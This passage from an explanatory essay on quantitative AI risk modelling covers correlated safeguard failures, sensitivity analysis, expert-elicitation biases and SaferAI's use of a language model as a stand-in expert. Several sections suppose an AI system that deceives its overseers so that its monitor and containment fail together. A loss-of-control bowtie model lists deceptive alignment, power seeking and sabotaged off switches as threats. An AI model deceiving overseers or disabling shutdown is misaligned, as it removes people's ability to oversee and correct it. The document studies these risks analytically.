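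Critics also objected to drawing each answer in a synthetic forecast from a different person. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, and random mixing removes that correlation. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the ordinary mean rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean to about 2.3%. Most of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts had combined answers from optimists and pessimists, which cut the ordinary mean by almost half. As in the two-valve problem, the inputs depend on a shared factor, here a general attitude to AI risk instead of a failure rate.

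### AI safeguards that may fail together

In pathway C of the invented model, the monitor and the containment each fail with probability 0.10. Suppose that these numbers come from separate tests, but both depend on how good the AI system is at deceiving its overseers. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is poor at this, in which case each defence fails 2% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is very good at it, in which case each fails 82% of the time. Each defence still has an average failure probability of 0.10.

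| | Poor deceiver (90%) | Skilled deceiver (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each defence fails | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Both fail | 0.0004 | 0.6724 | 0.0676 |
| Pathway C, per year | 0.000008 | 0.0134 | 0.00135 |

Multiplying the two defences' average failure rates gives a 0.01 probability that both fail, but the correct figure is almost seven times that. Using the correct figure raises pathway C from 0.0002 a year to 0.00135, above misuse at 0.001. Its share of the total rises from 12.5% to about 49%, even though neither defence's average failure rate has changed.

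Counting draws would misleadingly make Pathway C look like a minor concern here. It would outrank misuse in only 10% of draws, but in those draws it is more than 13 times as likely as misuse. Finding out which kind of system the developer has would be far more useful than slightly improving the estimate of either average.

A shared cause, such as a software fault that disables both defences, has a similar effect, but it remains even when the analyst knows every failure rate exactly. If a tenth of each defence's failures come from such a cause, the chance of both failing is about 0.018 instead of 0.01. Building the two defences differently might prevent such a failure.

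Little is known about how strongly the failures of real AI safeguards are correlated. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this matters, using ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten would fail together with probability one in 10 billion if their failures were independent, and one in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

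Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including deception that emerges early in training and sudden jumps in capability. Other combinations share fewer vulnerabilities. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, while representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly makes both fail is a system generalising from its safety training in dangerous ways.

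Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It assigns no probabilities to the seven conditions, so the number of weaknesses two techniques share doesn't show how often they would fail together. They could share five that almost never occur, or one that occurs constantly. The comparison also leaves out monitoring, so it gives no direct evidence about whether a monitor and containment would fail together. It is good evidence against assuming by default that techniques fail independently, but it doesn't provide an estimate to use instead.

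Shared failures can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. Suppose a developer has one defence that fails 10% of the time and can add another. The first candidate fails 5% of the time, always in cases that the existing defence also misses, so both fail together 5% of the time. The second candidate fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing defence, so both fail together only 2% of the time. The second candidate is therefore the better addition, even though it is less reliable on its own. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research, and argue that techniques with unusual weaknesses should often take priority over more dependable ones that fail in the same conditions as other techniques.

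## Does a sensitivity analysis rank the factors or the ranges assigned to them?

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a total risk is. A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs that uncertainty comes from. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, complain that modellers often confuse the two. Readers often make another mistake that matters more for rankings, which is to assume that the inputs causing the most uncertainty are the most important risk factors. An input's score depends on its role in the model and the width of the range someone chose for it, except in a single chain of steps, where it depends only on the width.

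### One factor at a time

In the simplest method, the analyst holds all inputs but one at their central values, moves that one to the bottom and top of its range, and records how far the total moves. The analyst repeats this for each input and draws the results as horizontal bars in a tornado chart, with the longest at the top.

In the notation used earlier, the total risk is R = aX + b. Moving X from a low value L to a high value U therefore changes the total by a(U − L), which is the factor's Birnbaum importance times the width of its range. Here are some bars for the invented model, whose total is 0.0016:

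| Factor | Range | Total risk | Length of bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: attempt | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.0011 to 0.0026 | 0.0015 |
| B: theft | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.0014 to 0.0020 | 0.0006 |
| C: containment fails | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.0015 to 0.0018 | 0.0003 |
| B: theft, wider range | 0.001 to 0.10 | 0.0012 to 0.0052 | 0.0040 |

In the first three rows, each range runs from half the central value to double it, so the factors rank in the same order as by FV. In the last row, the analyst is less certain about theft and gives it a wider range. This moves theft to the top of the chart, even though its central estimate is still 0.01 and the weights are just as secure.

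Like FV and RAW, the method misses interactions. Raising the failure probability of either the monitor or the containment alone from 0.10 to 0.50 adds 0.0008 to the total, but raising both adds 0.0048.

Saltelli and colleagues treat the ranges as the sides of a cube. Changing one input at a time tests only points inside the ball that touches the cube's faces, so it never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. That ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. With the invented model's eight inputs, it would fill about 1.6%.

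These percentages exaggerate the problem for a simple risk model, where the total follows a straight line as any one input changes and so always stays between its values at the two ends of that input's range. But the worst cases in such a model are at the corners, where several defences are weak together.

*Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024), a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports that 34% of the papers in a review by Saltelli and colleagues changed one factor at a time. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that this method is popular partly because its results are easy to interpret and small departures from a familiar baseline are less likely to crash the model. They also suggest a less innocent reason, that an honest analysis of all the uncertainty may produce an embarrassingly wide result, which tempts modellers to "massage"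 the input ranges. Narrowing an input's range for that purpose also lowers its place in the ranking.

### What a cheap screening run can dismiss

Screening methods identify inputs that matter so little that the analyst can fix them at one value. In Morris screening, the analyst changes one input at a time, from many starting points spread across the inputs' ranges. A large average effect marks an influential input. If the effect varies a lot between starting points, the input interacts with others or has a curved effect. With eight inputs and ten starting points, the method requires only 90 model runs.

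The extra starting points help in cases like this one. Suppose the developer estimates that the monitor misses misbehaviour 1% of the time and that containment fails between 2% and 50% of the time. With the monitor's miss rate held at 1%, moving the containment failure rate across its whole range changes the total risk by about 0.0001, or 7%. An analyst might reasonably fix the containment failure rate at 10% and stop studying it. But if the monitor misses 50% of cases, the same change in containment adds 0.0048, more than three times the whole estimated risk.

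Morris screening would probably catch this if the monitor's range extended to 50%. If the range ran only from 0.5% to 2%, no starting point would come near the dangerous region. An input can therefore look unimportant because the analyst gave a different input too narrow a range. It can also look unimportant if there are too few starting points and its interaction with another input matters only in a small part of their ranges.

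An analyst who specifies only a lower and an upper bound is still making an assumption about the values between them. Venton and Wright point out that sampling at random between two bounds assumes every value in between is equally likely. For a probability between 0.0001 and 0.1, this puts 90% of the samples above 0.01 and gives a mean of 0.05. Sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale instead puts a third of the samples above 0.01 and gives a mean of about 0.014. The choice of sampling method alone changes the pathway's average risk by a factor of about 3.5.

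### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods change all the inputs together and divide the variance of the result among them. The usual scores are Sobol indices, and each input has two:

- First-order index = V(E[Y|X]) / V(Y)
- Total index = E[V(Y | all inputs except X)] / V(Y)

Here Y is the total risk, X is the input, E is a mean and V is a variance. To calculate the first-order index of theft, the computer fixes theft at one value and averages the total risk over all the other inputs. It repeats this for many values of theft, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of the total risk. The result is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true probability of theft. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except theft, so it includes theft's interactions with the other inputs.

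An efficient version of the calculation needs about 10,000 runs for eight inputs and 1,000 samples, which is trivial for a spreadsheet but not for a slow physical simulation. The indices are estimates, so Venton and Wright recommend checking that they stabilize as the sample grows. They also suggest adding a dummy input that has no effect on the model, because any score it receives is error.

Sobol indices capture interactions of every kind, but there is no unique way to divide the variance among inputs that are correlated, as the failure rates of two valves would be if they came from the same records. The indices also depend on the probability distributions chosen for the inputs, the subject of *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018).

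Saltelli and colleagues want a sensitivity measure to depend on the range and shape of each input's distribution, since an input that hardly varies can't cause much uncertainty in the result. This is right if people set the ranges honestly, based on what they know. But poorly set ranges make the ranking unreliable, so Saltelli and colleagues ask auditors of policy models to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges.

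### In a chain, only the widths count

A pathway's probability is the product of its steps: R = X₁ × X₂ × X₃. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln R = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + ln X₃

If the inputs are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances:

V(ln R) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²

Each factor's share of the variance is its own σ² divided by this total. For lognormal inputs, σ is ln(error factor) / 1.645, and the 1.645 cancels:

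share of factor i = (ln EFᵢ)² / [(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + (ln EF₃)²]

The formula doesn't contain the medians, so a step with a median probability of 0.5 and one with a median probability of 0.0005 get the same share if they have the same error factor.

Suppose the three misuse steps in the invented model have error factors of 2, 3 and 10. The last column shows the result if an overconfident expert gives the safeguard an error factor of 3 instead of 10.

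| Step | Median | Error factor | Share of variance | Share with overconfident expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | 0.20 | 2 | 7% | 17% |
| Attack succeeds | 0.10 | 3 | 17% | 42% |
| Safeguard fails | 0.05 | 10, or 3 if overconfident | 76% | 42% |

The expert has learned nothing new about the safeguard, but its share of the uncertainty drops from three-quarters to the same share as the attack's success. The error factor of the whole pathway also falls from about 14 to 5.5, so the overall estimate looks much more precise.

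The order is the same for the risk itself as for its logarithm. The first-order Sobol indices are about 2%, 5% and 50%, and interactions account for the remaining 44%. The total indices, which count each interaction once for every input involved, are about 18%, 39% and 93%. The medians cancel out of these indices too.

A sensitivity analysis therefore ranks the steps of a single chain, which FV scores equally, but only by how wide the analyst made each distribution. If those widths reflect real ignorance, the ranking shows where better estimates would reduce uncertainty the most. It doesn't show which step contributes most to the harm.

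With several pathways, the sizes of the estimates matter again. For modest uncertainties, a factor contributes roughly FV² × σ² to the variance of the logarithm of total risk. An attempt at misuse has an FV of 0.625 and theft has an FV of 0.25, so theft needs a σ 2.5 times as large to contribute as much. If the attempt has an error factor of 2, theft would need an error factor of about 5.7. Few experts could say whether their error factor for theft should be 4 or 8, but that choice would decide which factor ranked higher.

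### Measures that use the whole distribution

Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but very different shapes, and risk analysts often worry about a long tail of severe outcomes. Some newer measures therefore compare whole distributions. One is named after Emanuele Borgonovo, whose reactor model with 44 events appeared earlier. It compares the distribution of the total risk with the distribution if one input were known, takes half the area between the two curves, and averages the result over the input's possible values. A score of 0 means that learning the input does not change the distribution of the total risk, and 1 is the maximum.

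An alternative called PAWN uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is easier to estimate. However, the user must choose how to group the samples and summarise the gaps. Venton and Wright describe a dispute in which critics showed that these choices could bias the scores, and PAWN's developers replied that the critics had used combinations of settings that an informed user would avoid.

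An input can contribute the most to the output's variance without having the largest effect on its whole distribution. One standard test model calculates how often a system fails from two initiating-event frequencies and five failure probabilities. When every input has an error factor of 2, one of the initiating-event frequencies has a first-order index of 0.37, about twice that of any other input. But it ranks third by the Borgonovo measure, with 0.17, behind two failure probabilities with 0.20 and 0.18. These three values are close and come from a simulation, so their order is uncertain. Both measures rank the same four inputs lowest.

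*Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance* (Narukawa, Guichard and Takata, 2026) proposes a measure based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is the square root of the average squared gap between matching percentiles of the two distributions. An input's importance is the average of these distances over its possible values.

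The squared distance splits exactly into the squared difference between the two means and a remainder, which includes changes in spread, skew and tails. An analyst can therefore see whether learning an input would mainly move the risk estimate or mainly change the uncertainty around it. The first part, averaged over the input's possible values, is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index, so only the second part adds information beyond that index.

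Narukawa and colleagues compared their Wasserstein measure with Borgonovo's on simple distributions. When they moved a normal distribution away from another of the same width, the Wasserstein measure grew in proportion to the shift, while Borgonovo's levelled off. Borgonovo's measure is 0.95 when the means are 4 standard deviations apart, so a shift of 10 can hardly raise it further. The Wasserstein measure also responded more clearly to rare, extreme outcomes, which matters for catastrophic risks. On most other changes, the two measures gave broadly similar results.

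Narukawa and colleagues tested the measure only on distributions they chose themselves, not on a real PRA model, so they haven't shown how often it would change a practical ranking. The measure also can't correct a badly chosen range. An expert who makes an input's range too narrow will lower its Wasserstein score along with its Sobol indices.

### A bowtie model of losing control of AI

A model posted in June 2026 estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, with threats on the left, loss of control in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers between them prevent the loss of control or limit the damage. The six threats are runaway self-improvement, power seeking, deceptive alignment (a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals), locked-in values that nobody can correct, sabotaged off switches, and malicious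 misuse.

The model multiplies each threat's base rate by the failure probabilities of its two or three preventive barriers. For deceptive alignment, the most likely values are 0.20 for the base rate and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 for the failure of the three barriers, which gives 0.027. The model then adds the results for the six pathways to get the total.

Every input has a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. A simulation with 1,000 draws gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

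The modellers then moved groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges and plotted the effects in a tornado chart. Threat base rates had the largest effect, changing the result by about 36% to 40%. Alignment techniques changed it by about 10.5%, governance and shutdown mechanisms by 5% to 6% each, and access control by about 4%.

The length of each bar is roughly the share of risk in the pathways that the group touches, multiplied by the group's relative range. For example, alignment techniques appear in three pathways that carry about 47% of the risk. Their failure probability is 0.45 with a range of 0.35 to 0.55, or 22% either way, and 47% of 22% is about 10.5%. The same calculation from the published inputs reproduces the other bars closely, and also gives the bars for two groups that the modellers didn't test:

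| Group | Share of risk in its pathways | Relative range | Calculated effect | Published effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six threat base rates | 100% | −36% to +40% | −36% to +40% | 36–40% |
| Compute controls | 46% | ±25% | ±11.5% | not tested |
| Alignment techniques | 47% | ±22% | ±10.5% | about 10.5% |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 35% | ±20% | ±7% | not tested |
| Governance | 35% | ±18% | ±6% | 5–6% |
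| Shutdown mechanisms | 18% | −29% to +35% | −5% to +6% | 5–6% |
| Access control | 19% | ±22% | ±4% | about 4% |

Compute controls, which limit the computing power available for AI, appear in three pathways. If grouped together, they would have replaced alignment techniques in second place. A policymaker who read only the published chart would not know that they could rank that high.

The threats' first-place ranking also depends on how the factors were grouped. The modellers varied all six base rates together, but only some of the barriers at a time. If they had varied each threat separately, malicious misuse would have had the longest bar of the six, at just under 10%, and alignment techniques would have ranked above every threat. If they had instead varied all 17 preventive barriers together, the risk would have ranged from about 7% to 22%, a change of −47% to +68%, and the barriers would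 have ranked first.

Grouping factors is reasonable in itself. Saltelli and colleagues consider the ability to treat a group as one factor a desirable property of a sensitivity measure, since a table of 23 scores is hard to read. But a bar for six threats covers much more than a bar for one kind of barrier.

The ranges are also partly arbitrary. All 17 preventive barriers have a range of 0.10 on either side of the most likely value, and the modellers note that they inferred several of these ranges because no source gave one. A fixed width is a larger proportion of a small number, so it favours barriers with lower failure probabilities. Compute controls, at 0.40, get a relative range of 25%, while hardware failsafes, at 0.65, get 15%. Halving the range for compute controls would cut their effect to under 6%, below that of governance.

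### Why the model's interval is so narrow

An interval of 11.3% to 14.4% is surprisingly precise for an event that has never happened. The modellers cite a survey whose answers on loss of control ranged from 10% to 80%. Their interval is narrow mostly because they treat all the inputs as independent, although they suggest that the narrowness shows consistency and robustness.

In each draw, the simulation picks values for six threats and 17 barriers separately, so high values and low values largely cancel. A typical pathway has a standard deviation of about 21% of its mean. If six such pathways are about equal in size and vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is only 21% / √6, or about 9%, of its mean. Adding more pathways of the same kind would make the total look even more precise without adding any knowledge about AI.

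If the inputs instead rose and fell together, with every one at its 5th percentile or every one at its 95th, the 90% interval would run from about 6% to 24%. That is more than five times as wide as the interval for independent inputs, even though each input's range is unchanged. Complete dependence is as unrealistic as complete independence, but there is good reason to expect some dependence, because many of the inputs came from the same few reports and surveys.

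The modellers state the independence assumption and warn that correlated failures could make the risk higher than they estimate. But their interval describes how much the estimate varies within the model, and gives little indication of how wrong 12.8% might be.

### What such a ranking is for

Aven and Nøkland (2010), in *On the use of uncertainty importance measures in reliability and risk analysis*, question what these measures add to traditional ones. They compare uncertainty importance measures with Birnbaum importance and improvement potential, which is how much a system would gain if one component worked perfectly.

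The two kinds of measure can give opposite answers. If the developer in the invented model had tested the misuse safeguard enough to know that its failure probability was exactly 0.05, the safeguard would add no uncertainty to the total and would rank last in any of these sensitivity analyses. It would still have an FV of 0.625, and improving it would still be one of the best ways to reduce the risk.

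Aven and Nøkland also distinguish observable quantities, such as whether a system fails, from "fictional" parameters that analysts construct to describe random variation. The annual risk of 0.0016 is such a parameter, since people can observe only whether the harm happens. If the analyst's uncertainty about the risk has a standard deviation of 0.002, the parameter's variance is 0.000004, while the variance of the event itself (1 if the harm happens, 0 if not) is about 0.0016. Learning the exact risk would therefore remove only 0.25% of the uncertainty about whether the harm happens this year. An input that explained 76% of the parameter's variance would explain less than 0.2% of the event's variance.

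The parameter is still useful, because a developer choosing between safeguards has to compare probabilities. But the calculation shows that a percentage can sound impressive to a reader who doesn't know what it is a percentage of.

Aven and Nøkland propose combining a traditional measure with a related uncertainty measure. In the invented model, the well-tested safeguard would score high on the first and zero on the second, while theft with a wide range might score moderately on both. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) favours the value of information, which ranks inputs by the expected gain from removing the uncertainty about each one and expresses that gain in money, such as 5,000 euros. To calculate the gain, the analyst must first specify what decision the information could change.

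## How do errors in expert judgement reach the ranking?

Experts supply many of the ranges and central values in an AI risk model. If an expert overestimates every probability by the same factor, pathways with equal numbers of steps stay in order and longer ones move up, just as they do under uniform caution. An error in one kind of input can reorder even equally long pathways. For example, an expert who overestimated the probability of misbehaviour by a factor of more than five, but judged everything else correctly, would rank pathway C of the invented model above misuse.

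Real errors rarely change every estimate by the same factor. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but their estimates for the two differed by a factor of only about 130.

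Participants usually knew which causes of death were the most and least common, but they overestimated dramatic ones. They estimated slightly more deaths from tornadoes than from asthma, which killed 19 times as many people, and more from homicide than from stomach cancer, which killed five times as many. Slovic and colleagues attribute much of this to "availability", the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind.

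Squeezing high and low values together can change a ranking even without vivid examples. Suppose an expert pulls every probability in the invented model towards 0.1 by multiplying the true value by 0.1 and taking the square root of the result. The probability of theft goes from 0.01 to 0.032, and the probability that harm follows goes from 0.04 to 0.063. The estimate for stolen weights then rises from 0.0004 to 0.002 a year and becomes the highest, while the estimate for misuse stays at 0.001. Misuse still ranks above misbehaviour, because this kind of error can't reorder pathways with the same number of steps. The participants in these studies were lay people, so security experts may squeeze their estimates much less.

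### Missing branches

In the best-known experiment on incomplete risk models, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some saw six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

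| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

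People who allowed for the missing branches would have given "all other problems" 46.8% in the first pruned tree and 61.1% in the second. That would have ranked it first in both trees, but it came third. The visible branches absorbed most of the missing share and kept their order. In the first pruned tree, each grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, so their relative sizes stayed roughly the same. In the second, the starting system's clear lead over ignition almost disappeared.

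Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did somewhat better than the students. With the first pruned tree, they gave "all other problems" 21.5%, while the estimates from mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. The category's share therefore rose by about 40% of the amount it should have, compared with 16% for the students. The mechanics' estimate for the fuel system more than doubled, from 9.6% to about 23%, but the two groups contained only 13 and 16 mechanics, so some of that increase may be due to chance.

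In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimated total while making the listed items look more important.

SaferAI's method has no "other" line, which would at least let experts account for what is missing. Murray and colleagues explain that a model with alternative routes to success would normally include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

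### How dividing a pathway raises its share

The car study also found that a branch seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a general version of this effect, partition dependence, in which people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among whatever events the analyst lists. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little.

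Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model that makes the effect easy to calculate. A judged probability is a weighted mix of the support for an event and an equal share. With n listed events and a weight w on the support, this can be written as:

judged share = w × supported share + (1 − w) / n

Suppose w is 0.6 and an expert has to divide the invented model's total risk among its pathways. The analyst may list internal misbehaviour as one pathway, or split it into two or four kinds.

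| Pathway | True share | C listed once | C listed as two | C listed as four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: misuse | 62.5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| B: stolen weights | 25% | 28.3% | 25% | 21.7% |
| C: misbehaviour, all kinds | 12.5% | 20.8% | 27.5% | 34.2% |

Under an equal split, each line gets the same share, so dividing misbehaviour into two lines moves it above stolen weights in the ranking, even though the expert has learned nothing new. A research group that specialises in one AI risk will describe it in more detail than the others, so its own pathway is the most likely to gain.

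The weight w = 0.6 is invented, and the true pull towards equal shares may be weaker. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a related set of experiments from 2003. It mostly confirmed partition dependence, but it found weaker effects and did not consistently reproduce two of the original results. In the example, C passes B after a two-way split only if w is below two-thirds.

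An analyst can test for the problem by asking one group about C as a whole and another about its two halves. If the answers are 20.8% and 27.5%, the formula gives w = 0.6 and a corrected share of 12.5%. But with only a few experts in each group, ordinary disagreement could easily obscure a difference of that size.

Dividing a pathway into successive steps is different, because the probabilities multiply. A yes-or-no question lists two events, so an equal split would pull each answer towards 0.5. Suppose a chain has eight steps, each with a true probability of 0.95, which gives 0.66 for the whole chain. With w at 0.8, an expert would give each step 0.86, and the chain would come to 0.30. The same expert would say 0.63 if asked about the whole chain at once. More alternatives therefore tend to raise a pathway's share, while more steps can lower it if each step is likely. Deliberate caution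 would instead raise the estimate for a long chain, so the direction of the distortion depends on which error the experts are making.

### Overconfidence makes close ranks look settled

People also give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people set bounds that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside those bounds, instead of 2%. In another study, when people gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answer was correct, they were right only 73% of the time.

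Experts can do just as badly when they go beyond their data. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. Slovic and colleagues point out that WASH-1400 set its bounds with the same procedure that had produced overconfidence in the laboratory.

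The effect on a ranking follows from the formula for how often two pathways swap places. Suppose the experts in the invented model give misuse and stolen weights error factors of 3. Their ranges then imply a 17% chance that stolen weights are the larger risk. If their 98% ranges miss the true value 20% of the time, the right error factor is about 7 and the chance rises to 30%. If they miss 50% of the time, the error factor is about 44 and the chance is 39%. These figures assume that the lognormal shape is right and only the width is wrong.

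Overconfidence can also change the order of the risks when analysts rank them by mean. In the earlier example, stolen weights had a median of 0.0004 and an error factor of 15, which gave a mean of 0.00155 and first place. An overconfident expert who chose an error factor of 5 would cut the mean to 0.00065, well below misuse at 0.00125. This error lowers the mean most for the least understood pathways, because more of their mean comes from the upper tail that the expert trims.

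### Combining several experts

Elicitation protocols are meant to reduce these errors before they enter the model. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and reasons as a group, then privately revise their estimates. The analyst then combines the revised estimates.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. People asked for a 98% range tend to make it too narrow. Letting experts choose the bounds and then state their confidence is meant to reduce that error.

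Discussion helps most when experts have read a question differently or when one of them knows something the others don't, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts also answer test questions to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will. The analyst scores each expert on calibration (whether the true values fall inside the expert's stated ranges as often as they should) and on how informative those ranges are. Experts with better combined scores get more weight, and those with very poor calibration may get none.

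Weights chosen to fit the test questions will look good on those questions, so a fair comparison with equal weights has to use different questions. Researchers still dispute how much of the advantage over equal weights remains in such comparisons. The test questions also need to resemble the real ones, which is harder to achieve for AI risk. An expert may be well calibrated about past ransomware payments and still have little idea how a future AI system would change them.

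The weight given to each expert can decide a ranking. Suppose nine experts all put misuse at 0.001 a year. Eight of them put theft of model weights at 0.0003, and the ninth puts it at 0.01. If all nine count equally, theft averages about 0.0014 and ranks above misuse. If the ninth expert's weight is cut to 5%, theft averages about 0.0008 and ranks below it.

| Rule for combining the nine | Stolen weights | Ranks first |
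| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.0003 | Misuse |
| Geometric mean | 0.00044 | Misuse |
| Ordinary mean, equal weights | 0.0014 | Stolen weights |
| Ninth expert gets no weight | 0.0003 | Misuse |

With an ordinary weighted mean, stolen model weights rank first if the ninth expert gets more than about 7% of the weighting, and equal weighting gives each expert 11%. The ordinary mean is the natural choice for expected harm if the ninth expert is as credible as the rest, but the order then depends entirely on one person. Readers could not see this from the combined ranking alone.

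### SaferAI's nine experts

Barrett and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for SaferAI's cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made estimates for one scenario, in which an organised criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. They answered twice, and between the rounds "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, led an online discussion. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

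The experts estimated how each risk factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert faced 50 sets of estimates per round. To save effort, Barrett and colleagues did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a damage estimate, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. Still, the disagreement means that the ranking of scenarios by expected damage may depend mostly on the inputs experts agree on least.

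Barrett and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, averaging 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline supplied, apparently overlooking it, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI capability on one factor. Mistakes like these can shift the average because there were only nine experts.

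The study gave every expert equal weight. Its simulation picked one expert for each draw and used that person's estimates for all the factors. This kept an optimist's or a pessimist's answers together, which Bates's synthetic forecasts did not. It also let an expert who gave high values throughout raise the mean of the whole scenario.

For a quantity such as damage, the model's average is:

mean = (bottom of range + 4 × most likely value + top of range) / 6

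If the most likely damage is $1 million and the range runs from $0.5 million to $20 million, the mean is about $4.1 million. If an overconfident expert puts the top of the range at $2 million, the mean falls to about $1.1 million. Overconfidence could therefore cut a scenario's expected damage by almost three-quarters, and move it down several places in a ranking, without changing the estimate of the most likely damage.

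SaferAI checked the baseline figures separately by giving a cybersecurity expert a model with 12 probabilities. It had falsified three of them, along with their reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one reviewer and one model, and a planted error may be easier to notice than an unintentional one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that experts who review a finished model may be drawn towards its numbers.

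### Language models as substitute experts

Because the process is so slow, SaferAI used human experts to estimate the effects of AI in only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

On the ransomware scenario, Barrett and colleagues found that the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. Barrett and colleagues call these low estimates conservative, though in nuclear safety a conservative estimate of risk is one that errs high.

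The risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, expected damage would be about 37 times too low even if the chance of success were exactly right. The actual gap was smaller, but in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

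The gap also changes which factor seems to cause the increase. Barrett and colleagues divide AI's effect among the factors according to the logarithm of how much AI multiplies each one. As an invented example, suppose experts expect AI to quadruple the number of attackers and the damage and to double the chance of success, while the language model agrees about success but gives estimates 70% lower for the other two.

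| Factor | Experts: multiplied by | Experts: share of increase | Language model: multiplied by | Language model: share of increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | 4 | 40% | 1.2 | 17% |
| Damage per attack | 4 | 40% | 1.2 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 20% | 2 | 66% |

The chance of success moves from last place to first, even though it is the only factor on which the two agree. A defender who relied on the language model would concentrate on blocking attacks and might neglect measures that limit the damage.

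Comparing scenarios raises a similar problem. Comparing the human result for the ransomware scenario with language-model results for the other eight would probably rank ransomware too high. Using the language model for all nine would be more consistent, but it would still rank scenarios too low where AI mainly increases the number of attackers or the damage.

Sometimes the language model replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one, which can accidentally make AI appear to reduce a risk. For example, if the language model raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.8 million to $2 million, the mean drops from the $4.1 million baseline above to about $1.3 million.

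The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the personas may have been too similar, although the questions could also have been easy. Five versions of one language model share its training, so their agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is right. The language model also sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI system that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense because that system could also solve all the easier ones.

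SaferAI's other tests were more favourable. The estimates changed sensibly when researchers varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences, and the language model's trends and reasons closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. But the two groups differed, so matching one doesn't establish accuracy.

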